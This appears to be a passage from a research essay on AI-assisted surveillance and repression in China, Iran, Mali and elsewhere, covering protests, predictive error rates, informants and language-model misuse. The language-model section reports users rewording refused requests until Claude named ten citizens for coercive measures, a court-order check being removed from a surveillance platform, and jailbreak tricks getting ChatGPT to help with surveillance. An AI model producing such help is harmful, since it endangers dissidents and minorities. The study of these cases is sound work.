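| Nepal, September 2025 | City cameras and the power to block social media | Police killed 19 people on the first day, and the prime minister resigned on the second |
| Madagascar, October 2025 | Suspected use of Predator, a program that infects phones | An elite army unit joined the protesters and took power |

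These cases are better evidence about digital surveillance in general than about AI, because none of the four countries is known to have used facial recognition on anything like China's scale. Nepal also had an elected government and fairly weak surveillance, so that government's fall is weak evidence about what protects a dictatorship. Digital tools also helped the protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh, as Feldstein and Joshi point out, but the army's behaviour mattered at least as much.

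Bangladesh is the most useful of the four cases because its police did find the organisers. Students began protesting in July 2024 against a quota that reserved government jobs for the families of veterans of the 1971 independence war. The government cut off the internet for several days. In late July, detectives took six of the movement's coordinators into custody, where they read out a statement calling off the protests. Other organisers said the police had forced the six to read it, and the demonstrations continued.

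By then many people were protesting about the killings rather than the quota. The UN human rights office estimates that as many as 1,400 people died between 1 July and 15 August, most of them shot by security forces. On the night of 4 August, the army's commanders decided that soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. The prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled to India the next day.

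Better software might have found the organisers who took over from the six, but it probably could not have saved Hasina at the end, when the whole country knew where the crowds were going and the army would not stop them. Iran's government, like Hasina's, intercepted communications, cut off the internet and killed large numbers of protesters, but its forces kept shooting. Bangladesh and Iran differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that the forces' obedience decided the outcome. Still, the governments of Syria and Madagascar also fell once soldiers fled or changed sides.

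### Why tracing is easier to document than prevention

China, Russia and Iran all used digital tools to find people after they had protested. The evidence for this is fairly solid, because tracing people produces detainees, charge sheets and sometimes a court judgment. Successful prevention may leave no evidence. Moscow's arrests before holidays are a rare exception, though nobody knows whether the people arrested would have protested.

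Outsiders can see the protests that surveillance fails to prevent, but usually not the ones it stops. Suppose 100 groups in a heavily watched country each plan a protest, and surveillance stops 90 of them. Outsiders see ten protests and may conclude that the cameras are useless. They would see the same number if only ten groups had planned protests and surveillance had stopped none. The mass protests in China and Iran therefore show that surveillance can fail, but not how often it does.

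In both countries where surveillance failed, a sudden shock or a deep crisis gave millions of people the same grievance, and the crowds soon grew too large for the police to stop by removing organisers. Surveillance probably works best against protests that a small group has to plan, such as a strike at one factory or a march by known activists. It probably works least well against mass protests, the kind rulers have most to fear from.

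Tracing can also prevent the next protest if it removes experienced organisers or frightens everyone else. Iran's warning texts offer an unusual chance to measure this, because some phones at the early gatherings received one and others apparently did not. A researcher with the location data could check which owners came back the following night, but the Iranian government and the phone companies hold that data and are unlikely to share it.

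## Errors, missing information and officials who do not act

To stop a protest before it starts, police have to find its organisers among millions of people who have not yet done anything. This is much harder than tracing people who have already attended one. Software may flag the wrong people, or learn from data in which people hide what they think. Even when it flags the right person, the officials who receive the alert may ignore it.

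### A few organisers on a long list

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a "calibration dilemma" that faces anyone who uses software to predict who is dangerous. The software typically gives each person a risk score, and somebody has to choose the score at which it flags a person to the police. Lowering that threshold catches more opponents but also produces more false positives, or harmless people flagged as threats, while raising it has the opposite effects.

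Because organisers are rare, even accurate software flags far more harmless people than organisers. Imagine a region of 10 million adults, of whom 1,000 organise protests. The software catches 99% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

- Organisers flagged: 0.99 × 1,000 = 990
- Harmless people flagged: 0.01 × 9,999,000 = 99,990

The police receive a list of 100,980 names, and fewer than one in a hundred belongs to an organiser. They can shorten the list by raising the threshold, but then more organisers escape. With invented but plausible error rates, the choice might look like this:

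| Threshold | Organisers caught | Organisers missed | Harmless people flagged | Organisers as share of list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 990 | 10 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Medium | 800 | 200 | 9,999 | 7% |
| High | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 33% |

Better software can reduce both kinds of error at once, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they conclude that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic". If the software still caught 990 organisers but wrongly flagged only one harmless person in 100,000, the list would have about 1,090 names, and about nine tenths of them would be organisers. The arithmetic shows how accurate the software has to be, but whether it can be that accurate depends on the task.

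Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well when police already have a suspect and want to confirm who the person is. A face belongs to one person, so sharper cameras and more photographs reduce errors. Behaviour is harder to predict because it can depend on events that have not happened yet. Whether a worker organises a strike next month, for example, may depend on a future argument with a foreman, which no record of the worker's past contains. Predictions will therefore probably stop getting more accurate long before the error rate falls to one in 100,000.

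Since March 2022, China's government has required large platforms to register details of recommendation systems that could influence public opinion, and to update them when a system changes. Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as a sign that the state is struggling over how much error to tolerate. But the register covers what platforms recommend to their users, so it reveals little about how police choose whom to investigate.

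### What false alarms cost a regime

Police can use the list to decide whom to check next, without arresting everyone on it. If an officer spends two hours on each of the 100,980 names, the checks take about 202,000 hours. That is a year's work for roughly 100 officers, a number that a region of 10 million people could spare.

Checking the names also improves the list. If officers keep 90% of the organisers and clear 95% of the others, 891 organisers and about 5,000 harmless people remain. A second check of the same quality leaves 802 organisers and 250 harmless people, so three quarters of those left are organisers. This works only if the second check uses different evidence, because two checks that rely on the same neighbour's gossip will mostly make the same mistakes.

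Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that human checks create a backlog, which removes the speed that made AI attractive. Whether a backlog forms depends on how often the list changes. If the software produced 100,980 new names every week, the first check alone would occupy more than 5,000 officers.

Chinese police already seem to manage lists of about this size. In an interview with Cheung (2024, *Minxin Pei*), the political scientist Minxin Pei estimates that the state's mass surveillance programmes cover between 0.76% and 0.91% of the population. In a region of 10 million, that would be 76,000 to 91,000 people, slightly fewer than the software flagged in the example. Pei thinks the system works because the number is small, and that it could be overwhelmed if the share of potential threats rose from 1% to 2%.

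A regime may also be willing to detain innocent people. In Xinjiang the authorities detained about two thirds of the people the region's platform flagged in one week. Anastasopoulos and Lian object that people learn from such mistakes that obedience will not keep them safe, which would weaken their reason to obey. In the example, however, obedience still greatly lowers the chance of detention. If police detained everyone on the list, an organiser would face a 99% chance of detention and anyone else a 1% chance. The gap between those chances creates the deterrent, even though almost everyone detained would be innocent.

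The larger risk for the regime is anger, since 100,000 innocent detainees have several hundred thousand relatives and friends. There is little direct evidence of how often such anger leads to protest. Chen and Zhan found that Chinese internet users support surveillance less when they learn about its political uses, but this finding concerns opinion rather than protest.

Anastasopoulos and Lian rely mainly on evidence from China's Covid controls. They argue that health codes wrongly confined people, grievances built up until the protests of November 2022, and Beijing then abruptly relaxed the rules. They call this cycle of tightening and loosening "threshold whiplash". But the lockdowns confined whole buildings and districts, however the software classified each resident, and the government was probably about to change its policy anyway. A better test would compare the number of subsequent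 protests in districts where the same software wrongly flagged different numbers of people.

Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that visible errors reduce fear. Rulers benefit when people believe that AI sees everything, which the two researchers call the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know if a guard is watching. They cite research showing that people become less willing to defer to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. That research may not apply here, because people can't ignore the police the way they can ignore a navigation app they no longer trust. After learning that police software often picks the wrong person, some people will take more risks and others will become even more careful.

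### Learning from people who hide what they think

The error rates in the example assume that the software learned from good data. Political scientists have long argued that dictators lack such data, because people who fear punishment pretend to be loyal. Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts extended the argument to AI in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023). They argue that censorship and propaganda make a country's data more uniform, which affects any AI trained on it.

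A state's own repression can leave its censorship software with too few examples of criticism to learn from. Companies can train the software on posts that human censors deleted and posts they left up, so that it learns which words and images are associated with deletion. Suppose 5,000 of every 100,000 posts openly criticize the government. After a crackdown, frightened users write only 200 critical posts per 100,000, and half of those use puns or code words that can make them look harmless. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) compares this to facial recognition that makes more mistakes because its training photographs were unbalanced.

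In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang reports that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, especially during political crises. The finding draws on an AI experiment and data on censorship in China. More data did not easily solve the problem. This makes sense because additional posts from frightened people would leave out the same opinions. Crises also produce new symbols, such as the blank sheets of paper that protesters in China held up in November 2022, which censors had little reason to mark as subversive before then.

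Yang also found that information from freer countries can make the software better at censoring, probably because people there say openly what users in China only hint at. A regime can therefore replace some of the examples its own repression has removed, as long as critics abroad discuss the same subjects in similar language.

Lower accuracy also matters less for censorship than for arrests. A censor who is unsure can delete a post with few consequences, so in quiet times poor software mainly means that more harmless posts disappear. Yang found the software least reliable in a crisis, when missing a post is the more serious error because the post can spread widely before a human censor sees it.

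Missing information can also make errors grow. If police records show more trouble in one district, software that predicts trouble will send more patrols there. The patrols will then record more trouble, which seems to confirm the prediction, while a quieter district with angrier residents gets no attention. This can also happen in a democracy, but Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) argues that the problem is likely to be worse under authoritarian rule, where critics have fewer ways to expose the mistake. The argument is plausible, but the article does not measure the effect.

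### Private messages and phone locations

Yang's test concerns censorship, but police have other data, such as private messages. People are usually more candid in these than in public, so police who read them may find opinions that never appear in posts. Police learn less this way once people know about the surveillance, but even guarded messages show who talks to whom, which helps police map a group once they have identified one member.

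Location data can expose people regardless of what they say. A woman may praise the Communist Party online every day, but if her phone spends each Friday evening in the same flat as the phones of four known labour activists, the police have a reason to investigate her. To hide this contact, she has to change her behaviour as well as her words.

Some people try to avoid being tracked. The New York Times describes Zhang Yuqiao, a 74-year-old who has petitioned the government for most of his adult life and seeks compensation for the torture of his parents during the Cultural Revolution. He used to reach Beijing by keeping off the main highways. Now he turns off his phones, pays in cash and buys several train tickets to false destinations. Most people would not go to this trouble, but experienced organisers might, so location data are probably least complete for the people police most want to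 find.

If police treated silent phones as suspicious, they would add another 100,000 names to the list on a day when 1% of the 10 million adults in the example switched off their phones.

Location data also show where people were, but not why. For example, visitors to a government office include both petitioners and people renewing a licence. To learn how people move before a protest, software needs data on many past protests with known participants, and a government that prevents most protests will have few of these. When police already have a name or a place to start from, as they did after the protests of 2022, messages and location data therefore avoid much of the problem Yang describes. They help police much less in finding organisers they don't already know about.

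### From an alert to a knock on the door

A correct alert has no effect until someone acts on it. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, Lian (2026) argues that AI can show a ruler what people are doing, but the ruler still relies on people to carry out coercion, and they can "shirk, defect, or disobey". The title borrows a term from delivery and telecommunications for the final stretch to each customer's home, which is often the hardest part.

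Some officials shirk, such as a patrolman who records a visit to a dissident that he never made. If many do the same, the regime gets worse at preventing opposition day to day, though it may survive for years. But it can fall in a day if soldiers disobey an order to fire or defect to the other side, as happened to some of the governments that fell in 2024 and 2025.

Some officials want to act but lack the means. For *How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?*, Zhang, Xu and Liu did fieldwork in a county internet-control office in eastern China, which they call a "toothless tiger" because it had too little technology and power. The data also often depend on people. *Weaving the Net* (Zhao and Douglas-Jones, 2023) describes how the city of Shenzhen has recruited workers since 2013 to produce a daily set of data for its "Smart Brain".

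### Informants and party cells

Pei argues in his book *The Sentinel State* that political control in China owes more to organisation than to facial recognition. The Communist Party has cells throughout society and can call on neighbourhood committees, activists and other helpers who are not on the security payroll. He estimates that the party has as many as 15 million informants.

Most of these informants seem to report to local party bodies. Only about 3% of their information concerns people the state regards as enemies, such as dissidents and members of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, and the rest is about what is going on in society. Frightened people leave this kind of social information out of their posts, so informants may partly fill the gaps in the data.

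The police also run their own spies. A police gazette from Shaanxi province suggests that about 10% of these spies infiltrate criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches. Another 40% watch places such as stations and libraries, and the rest gather general intelligence. Pei thinks spies are harder to evade than cameras, because people can defeat facial recognition with a mask or hat but do not know which of their colleagues is an informant.

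Pei's figure of 15 million amounts to about one informant for every 93 people in China. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, are the standard example of surveillance by informers. They had about one for every 85 people in 1989, the year the regime collapsed, so a dense network of informants does not guarantee a regime's survival. If the Chinese state is better at control than East Germany was, something other than the number of informants per person must explain it. Pei accepts that technology is part of the explanation, since police in Shanghai can locate a visitor from Beijing as soon as he turns on his phone.

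His sources are mainly yearbooks in which local agencies describe their own achievements, so some of the 15 million may rarely report anything. These sources show how the network operates but do not measure how much protest it prevents.

Guo (2024), in *Under Watchful Eyes*, compares people and cameras more directly. Her statistical analysis found that both human and digital surveillance reduce protest. But adding human agents also made complaints less likely to escalate into unrest, while adding cameras did not. The agents know their neighbours' worries, so they can promise help to one person and threaten another. This supports Pei's view of cameras but may not hold for AI, since *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* linked facial recognition, though not cameras alone, to fewer protests.

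### Using technology to supervise patrols

Technology may also make the human network more reliable. Grid workers patrol Chinese neighbourhoods, each covering roughly 1,000 people or 300 households. According to Guo's interviews, many neighbourhoods scored these workers each month with a 10-point penalty system, and lost points could mean lower pay. A worker lost one point for failing to visit people considered a threat or for not keeping patrol records, and two to five points for failing to settle complaints and prevent collective action.

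This gives agents a strong reason to prevent unrest, but also a reason to hide it. If an agent loses half her points when her superiors learn of a gathering, she may prefer not to report a small one. Chinese officials have faced similar incentives with economic data. *Juking the Stats*, a study of manipulated statistics, explains that lower officials have reason to distort economic figures because they know their superiors use those figures to judge them.

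Digital monitoring of grid workers, with tools such as phone tracking, body cameras and "smart platforms" that use AI, may reduce shirking. According to the Population Studies and Training Center, Han Zhang's study of surveillance contracts found that protests fell significantly in cities that adopted this monitoring. Zhang calls this a "two-layer panopticon", in which the state watches its citizens and also the people who watch them. If he is right, Pei's contrast between technology and people is partly misleading, because technology can work by making people do their jobs.

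The Population Studies and Training Center describes the fall in protest as statistically significant but does not say how large it was. Cities that supervise their staff closely may also be better at settling disputes, which would reduce protest without any tracking. A location record can show that a worker walked down a street, but not that she talked to anyone or reported truthfully.

Location tracking also does little to stop disobedience. A manager can cut the pay of one worker who stays at home, but a ruler cannot easily punish an entire army unit that refuses to shoot, and he may need to know about the refusal before it happens. Zhang's findings are therefore much better evidence that tracking reduces everyday shirking than that it prevents the failures that bring down regimes.

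### Fewer police, but perhaps not fewer people

If surveillance AI replaces labour, a regime depends on fewer people who might fail to carry out its orders. Beraja and colleagues found that police hiring fell after departments bought facial recognition, but the average prefecture in their data hired only 59 officers a year. Even if purchases halved that number, a prefecture would hire about 30 fewer officers a year, and the average prefecture has several thousand. It would take many years for such a change to shrink the force noticeably.

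The figure also leaves out most of the people Pei and Guo describe, because grid workers and neighbourhood agents are not police officers. If a city hired 30 fewer police and 60 more grid workers, the hiring data would still make it look as if software had replaced people.

Pei doubts that technology saves money. Cameras need cleaning, repairs and upgrades, and local governments, which fund 85% of China's domestic security budget, are under financial strain. He expects them to cut technology spending first. His doubt is compatible with the hiring result, since software may reduce the need for patrols and still cost more than it saves.

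### The red codes in Henan

Officials can also use a system for purposes its designers did not intend. In 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze customers' deposits amid a corruption scandal. Depositors planned to travel to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money. Many then found that the Covid health codes on their phones had turned red, although they had no known contact with the virus. The red codes barred them from trains and public places. City investigators later said that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and the city punished five officials.

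Anastasopoulos and Lian present the case as proof that officials could use the health code whenever it was politically convenient. The case had nothing to do with the calibration dilemma, though, because the officials already knew whom they wanted to stop and the software did not have to predict anything. They targeted those people accurately.

The red codes delayed the depositors but did not stop them. They could see their own codes, compared them and realised what they had in common. The scandal became national news. In July hundreds of people demonstrated outside the central bank's branch in Zhengzhou, where men in plain clothes beat them. Within days, the authorities announced they would begin repaying the smaller depositors.

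The episode shows how easily officials can turn a working system against a new group, which makes such systems more dangerous than their stated purpose suggests. It also harmed the central government. Local officials had used a public health tool to contain a local banking scandal, so people across China had cause to wonder whether red codes were assigned for health or political reasons.

### Surveillance of officials

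Rulers can use AI to watch officials like those in Henan. In *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, Feldstein counts this among AI's main advantages for autocrats, because it helps them deal with disloyal subordinates. Nagawa (2026) explains in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants have been able to resist abuses of power partly because politicians could not see everything they did. States now collect more data on their own staff, and AI can combine records that used to sit in separate systems, so a leader can identify and punish disloyal officials in large numbers.

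China has tried to catch corrupt officials with Zero Trust, an AI system that combined more than 150 government databases and could flag suspicious changes in officials' affairs. It operated in only 30 counties and cities but helped catch 8,721 officials, according to Chen in *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*. Gunitsky (2026) writes in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that officials resisted the system and local governments began to withdraw it in 2019.

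A rough calculation shows why they might have objected. The system caught an average of about 290 officials in each place. At the same rate, it would have caught about 830,000 across China's roughly 2,860 counties and city districts. The 30 places may not have been typical, but no government could easily dismiss that many officials and still function, because even a ruler who uses AI to punish some subordinates needs the rest to cooperate.

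The retreat was temporary. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports that in January 2025 investigators in Zhejiang province detained an official who had taken bribes from bidders, after AI flagged possible misconduct in several public tenders. Kam (2025), in *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive*, describes a wider campaign that uses tools such as DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model. These systems look for corruption, but Pei points out that the party often finds it easier to accuse a disloyal official of corruption than of disloyalty. A system that detects bribes would increase the number of officials the party could accuse.

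Gunitsky, who developed his argument with the security researcher Bruce Schneier, thinks automation makes rulers dependent in a new way on the engineers who maintain their surveillance systems. These engineers can decide which threats a system flags and how quickly an alert reaches the ruler, who lacks the knowledge to check their work. Gunitsky calls them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and sometimes betrayed them. During a coup, the engineers could delay warnings or disable a recognition system.

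Gunitsky's evidence for this scenario is indirect. When technology workers began leaving Russia in 2022, the government exempted them from conscription and subsidised their mortgages. It evidently considered them hard to replace, though it may have been worried about the economy as much as surveillance. Unless AI eventually replaces both enforcers and engineers, a ruler who automates surveillance will still depend on people. He may find it easier to watch and reward 50 engineers than 50,000 police officers, but one disloyal engineer could disable the whole system, which is far more damaging than a lazy patrolman leaving one street unwatched.

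## What language models add to censorship and surveillance

Most of the effects measured so far come from facial recognition that police bought before 2020, or from older databases and cameras. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read, translate, summarise and write text, which security services used to need many analysts, translators and censors to do.

Older software could also sort text, but people usually had to train it for each task on thousands of labelled examples. A language model can start from a written instruction, such as to list every post that invites people to a demonstration. Suppose a city office wants to check 1 million posts a day, and one employee can read 2,000. Reading them all would take 500 employees. If a model reads everything and passes on the most suspicious 1%, five employees can read those. The model will miss some posts,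 and frightened people may write little worth finding, but the office can now screen far more posts than its staff could read.

Public debate often mixes up plans for such systems with systems in use. A use is *proposed* if someone has written a plan, *attempted* if someone has tried to build or run it, and *deployed* if an agency or its contractor relies on it. It is *shown to work* only if it changed what its targets did or believed. Good evidence takes four uses as far as deployment, but none of them clearly to the last stage:

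| Use | Furthest stage | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring posts and messages | Deployed | Fewer staff produce more reports, with unknown effects on arrests and protest |
| Censorship | Deployed in Chinese chatbots | Chatbots withhold answers, with unknown effects on beliefs |
| Propaganda | Deployed | Most posts reach few people, though some articles reach real news outlets |
| Harassment of exiles | Deployed | Some targets may have lost reach, while others carry on |

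Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that make ChatGPT and Claude. They can read what users typed, which outside researchers almost never can. But they choose which cases to publish, and they cannot see what agencies do with other companies' models.

### From sales pitches to daily police work

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes an early case in which operators, probably in China, used ChatGPT to correct code and write sales pitches for a tool called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to the pitches, the tool searched X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms for conversations about Chinese politics, especially calls to attend human rights demonstrations, and sent the results to Chinese authorities. The operators also asked ChatGPT to proofread claims that their findings had reached Chinese embassies and agents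 monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

The tool's code mostly relied on a small version of Llama, a model from Meta that anyone can download, and ChatGPT did not do the monitoring itself. OpenAI banned the accounts, but a ban does not affect copies of Llama on other people's computers. OpenAI also could not see whether anyone had used the tool. The only evidence that the system worked is a sales pitch, though the case is good evidence that someone tried to build one.

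Other users asked only for plans. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes one who wanted project plans for a "probe" that would scan social media for political, ethnic and religious content. Another, probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for comparing transport bookings with police records to warn when "high-risk" people linked to the Uyghurs travelled. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a request for a system that would automatically collect posts by "key persons". ChatGPT replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing data.

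Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) made the evidence much stronger by describing state agencies and their contractors using Claude in routine work. An account linked to a Chinese city's cyber police used Claude to collect posts, query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on sensitive incidents. A local state security bureau produced daily briefings on activists abroad and wrote a manual so that colleagues could do the same.

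In a related case, a police academy student asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after the student reworded the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens for measures such as coercive questioning, close monitoring and interception before they could petition. Anthropic does not report what happened to the ten.

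Some of these operations were small. One contractor's system processed 15 to 30 or more news articles a day, few enough for one person to read easily. The system probably helped mainly with writing, since Claude turned each article into an official briefing with a sensitivity score and the approved political vocabulary.

Another Chinese operation saved far more labour. According to Anthropic, a unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups replaced many teams of analysts with a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and members of Falun Gong, and its files listed weaknesses that officials could exploit. If one officer had to review 2,000 files a month, he or she would have about five minutes for each. The office may therefore produce many more files without learning much more about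 the people in them.

In Iran, two units linked to domestic security agencies used Claude mainly to write software. One built a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that collected the identities of social media users. The other analysed 155,216 tweets and identified 39 opposition accounts. Its parent organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year, less than one in 10,000 of the population. This suggests the surveillance targeted selected people, although the database behind it was much larger.

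Mali's surveillance system covers almost everyone in the country. A single consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build the state intelligence service a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and a language model writes a file on any phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the check for a court order removed from the part that writes the files.

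Anthropic banned the consultant, but the platform kept running because it used other models on local computers. A few years earlier, Mali would probably have needed a foreign supplier or a team of engineers to build the platform. The case supports Carrozza and colleagues' argument that new tools matter most to governments without a surveillance network like China's.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI is making state surveillance cheaper rather than changing whom governments target (Sabin, 2026, *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*). The cases fit that description, since most of the targets were dissidents and minorities these governments had long pursued. But cheaper surveillance can increase the number of targets. A police force that could afford files on 500 known activists might add 5,000 of their friends once each file costs almost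 nothing.

None of these cases includes counts of arrests or protests from before and after the agency adopted a language model. They show that the software helped officials produce reports, but not that it helped them stop opponents who would otherwise have escaped notice.

### Censorship of posts and of answers

Language models can help censors judge posts that contain no banned word. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of about 133,000 examples for a system that used a language model to flag sensitive content. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police officers. The system was clearly more than a proposal, but the leak did not reveal who built it or whether any platform used it to delete posts.

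Censorship inside Chinese chatbots is much better documented. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models (DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie Bot, BaiChuan and ChatGLM) and to models from elsewhere. They drew the questions from sources such as events that China had censored on social media and Wikipedia pages it had blocked. DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of the questions and Ernie Bot 32%, compared with less than 3% for OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama. When the Chinese models did respond, their answers were shorter and less accurate.

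Refusal rates depend heavily on the questions. In January 2025, the software company Promptfoo tested DeepSeek's R1 model with 1,360 prompts on topics sensitive in China, and R1 refused about 85% of them. That is more than twice the rate for the DeepSeek model in the other study, but the two rates are not directly comparable because Promptfoo chose its prompts to provoke refusals. Neither rate measures how often ordinary users encounter censorship, since most of them ask about everyday topics such as homework or recipes.

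A chatbot's incomplete answer may help a government censor a subject more than a refusal would. A student who asks about the 1989 Tiananmen protests and gets a refusal learns that the subject is sensitive, and may look elsewhere. If the chatbot instead gives a fluent summary that leaves out the killings, the student may not realise anything is missing.

Pan and Xu measured what the models wrote, but not what users believed afterwards. Other experiments show that chatbots can change political opinions. In a study of almost 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots were most persuasive when they filled their arguments with factual claims. But those chatbots were told to persuade, whereas a censored chatbot mostly leaves information out. Researchers could test the effect of censorship more directly by randomly assigning people to use a censored or an uncensored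 chatbot for a month, then asking what they know about events such as Tiananmen.

### Propaganda that few people see

Language models make propaganda easier to write, but writing it was rarely the main difficulty. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who edited internal reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". According to one report, 300 people in a single province worked on influencing opinion online. According to another, a unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments.

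The same user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later reports suggest that the campaign went ahead without it. OpenAI found matching videos on YouTube, none with more than four views, and a cartoon elsewhere with 108 views.

AI-written posts reach more people when an account with real followers publishes them. OpenAI found that some posts from a Russian network received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, and it attributes much of the difference to how popular the accounts were. AI-written text can also reach readers through real news outlets. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that placed AI-written articles in mainstream Latin American media.

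OpenAI rates how far influence operations spread on a scale from 1 to 6. In October 2026, it disclosed a Russian campaign in Latin America in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The campaign was the first OpenAI had disrupted that it rated a 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

AI-written text probably contributed little to that reach. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior, but also to create fake leaked documents. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research centre that the operators ran in Latin America. Much of what the centre published appears to be original research by local employees rather than ChatGPT output. The employees did not know that they were working for Russians.

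Foreign propaganda also has little direct effect on whether a regime survives at home. The most relevant domestic case is a "cognitive warfare" centre in the Iranian city of Mashhad, which Anthropic says used Claude to plan its campaigns. Dozens of activists repackaged material from the security services to make it seem to come from independent voices, and the centre paid to promote it on more than 100 channels across Iranian platforms. Anthropic rated the wider set of Iranian operations 3 on the same scale, which measures how far content spreads but not whether anyone believes it.

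Yoo and Moon found that autocrats who used more online disinformation were more likely to stay in power, but their data end in 2014. Language models would strengthen that effect only if rulers had been short of disinformation. A government that controls television can already reach its citizens, so the larger gain may come from tailoring messages to small groups.

### Reaching exiles

Dissidents who leave a country are beyond the reach of its police and often live among people whose languages the police do not speak. Language models remove much of that language barrier. Anthropic describes an operator, probably a contractor for Chinese state security, who spoke no Arabic but used Claude for several days to try to recruit people in Syria to inform on Uyghur fighters there. Claude wrote messages in the local dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and checked whether the operator's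 cover story was convincing.

The operator also used Claude to search conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups for people who were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. Some had relatives in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese authorities could use to pressure them. Claude refused some requests, including help with covert interrogation. Anthropic suspects that the operator was preparing to hand recruits to a case officer, but does not know whether anyone agreed to inform.

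Most of the harassment that OpenAI's law enforcement user described can be done without a language model. Officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, and posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident about public statements. The user's reports also described a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, with pictures of a gravestone, which circulated in 2023. AI helped with translation, profiling and making fake "screenshots" to accompany complaints to social media companies. The reports mention trials of Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, that run on the police's own computers.

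The user claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. Operators said they had provoked one dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X, filed thousands of complaints about his replies and created dozens of accounts that imitated his. OpenAI found some support for this in November 2025, when X had restricted Hui's account and imitations appeared ahead of it in searches. But X could have restricted it for other reasons, and Hui was still posting. Another target, Li Ying, who is known as "Teacher Li" and publishes protest footage from China, was also still posting.

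*How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026) describes a reported case from 2025 in which people linked to the Chinese state circulated a deepfake video of Rushan Abbas, who runs a Uyghur rights group in the United States. The paper acknowledges that evidence on such tactics is incomplete, and it discusses tools that governments could use as well as tools already in use. Its example of an Egyptian system that scans social media for 26 topics closely resembles a system that Egypt's interior ministry sought bids for in 2014. Automated monitoring of exiles is therefore older than language models, which mainly make it cheaper and extend it to more languages.

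### How much refusals help

Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but the models don't do so consistently. For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, Hussain (2026) sent the public version of ChatGPT 110 requests for help with surveillance between March and May 2026. Half were in plain language and half used known tricks for getting around safeguards. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 that used tricks. Sometimes it stated a refusal and then helped anyway.

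Hussain chose the requests to show what kinds of help ChatGPT might give, so the 60% figure does not measure how often it helps with surveillance requests in general. The two sets of requests also covered different tasks, so the gap between 33 and 40 does not measure how well the tricks work. The study judged ChatGPT's answers but did not test whether someone could use them to build a working system.

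Anthropic's cases suggest that refusals are uneven because a request to build a database or a browser extension can look ordinary when the user does not explain its purpose. Claude refused the Iranian units' explicit requests to profile people but helped with many of their software tasks.

Even if Anthropic's models refused every repressive request, the effect would be limited, because users can switch to freely available models, as Klein says some did when Anthropic's safeguards became too troublesome. None of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models. If older models are good enough for this work, a company cannot prevent it by restricting only its newest ones.

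### Who gains more from cheap labour

Feldstein and Joshi argue that AI gives governments scale, speed and efficiency, and that falling costs are spreading these advantages to poorer states. They also think the same technologies help citizens organise, expose corruption and hold governments to account. Their examples of citizens succeeding, from Hungary, Nepal and Bangladesh, mainly involve social media and new channels for news, so these cases are not evidence that language models helped.

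Activists could plausibly gain a great deal from language models. A group with five volunteers can now use them to translate witness statements into ten languages or search thousands of leaked contracts for a minister's relatives. A Chinese province that already has 300 people working online has less need for the labour they add.

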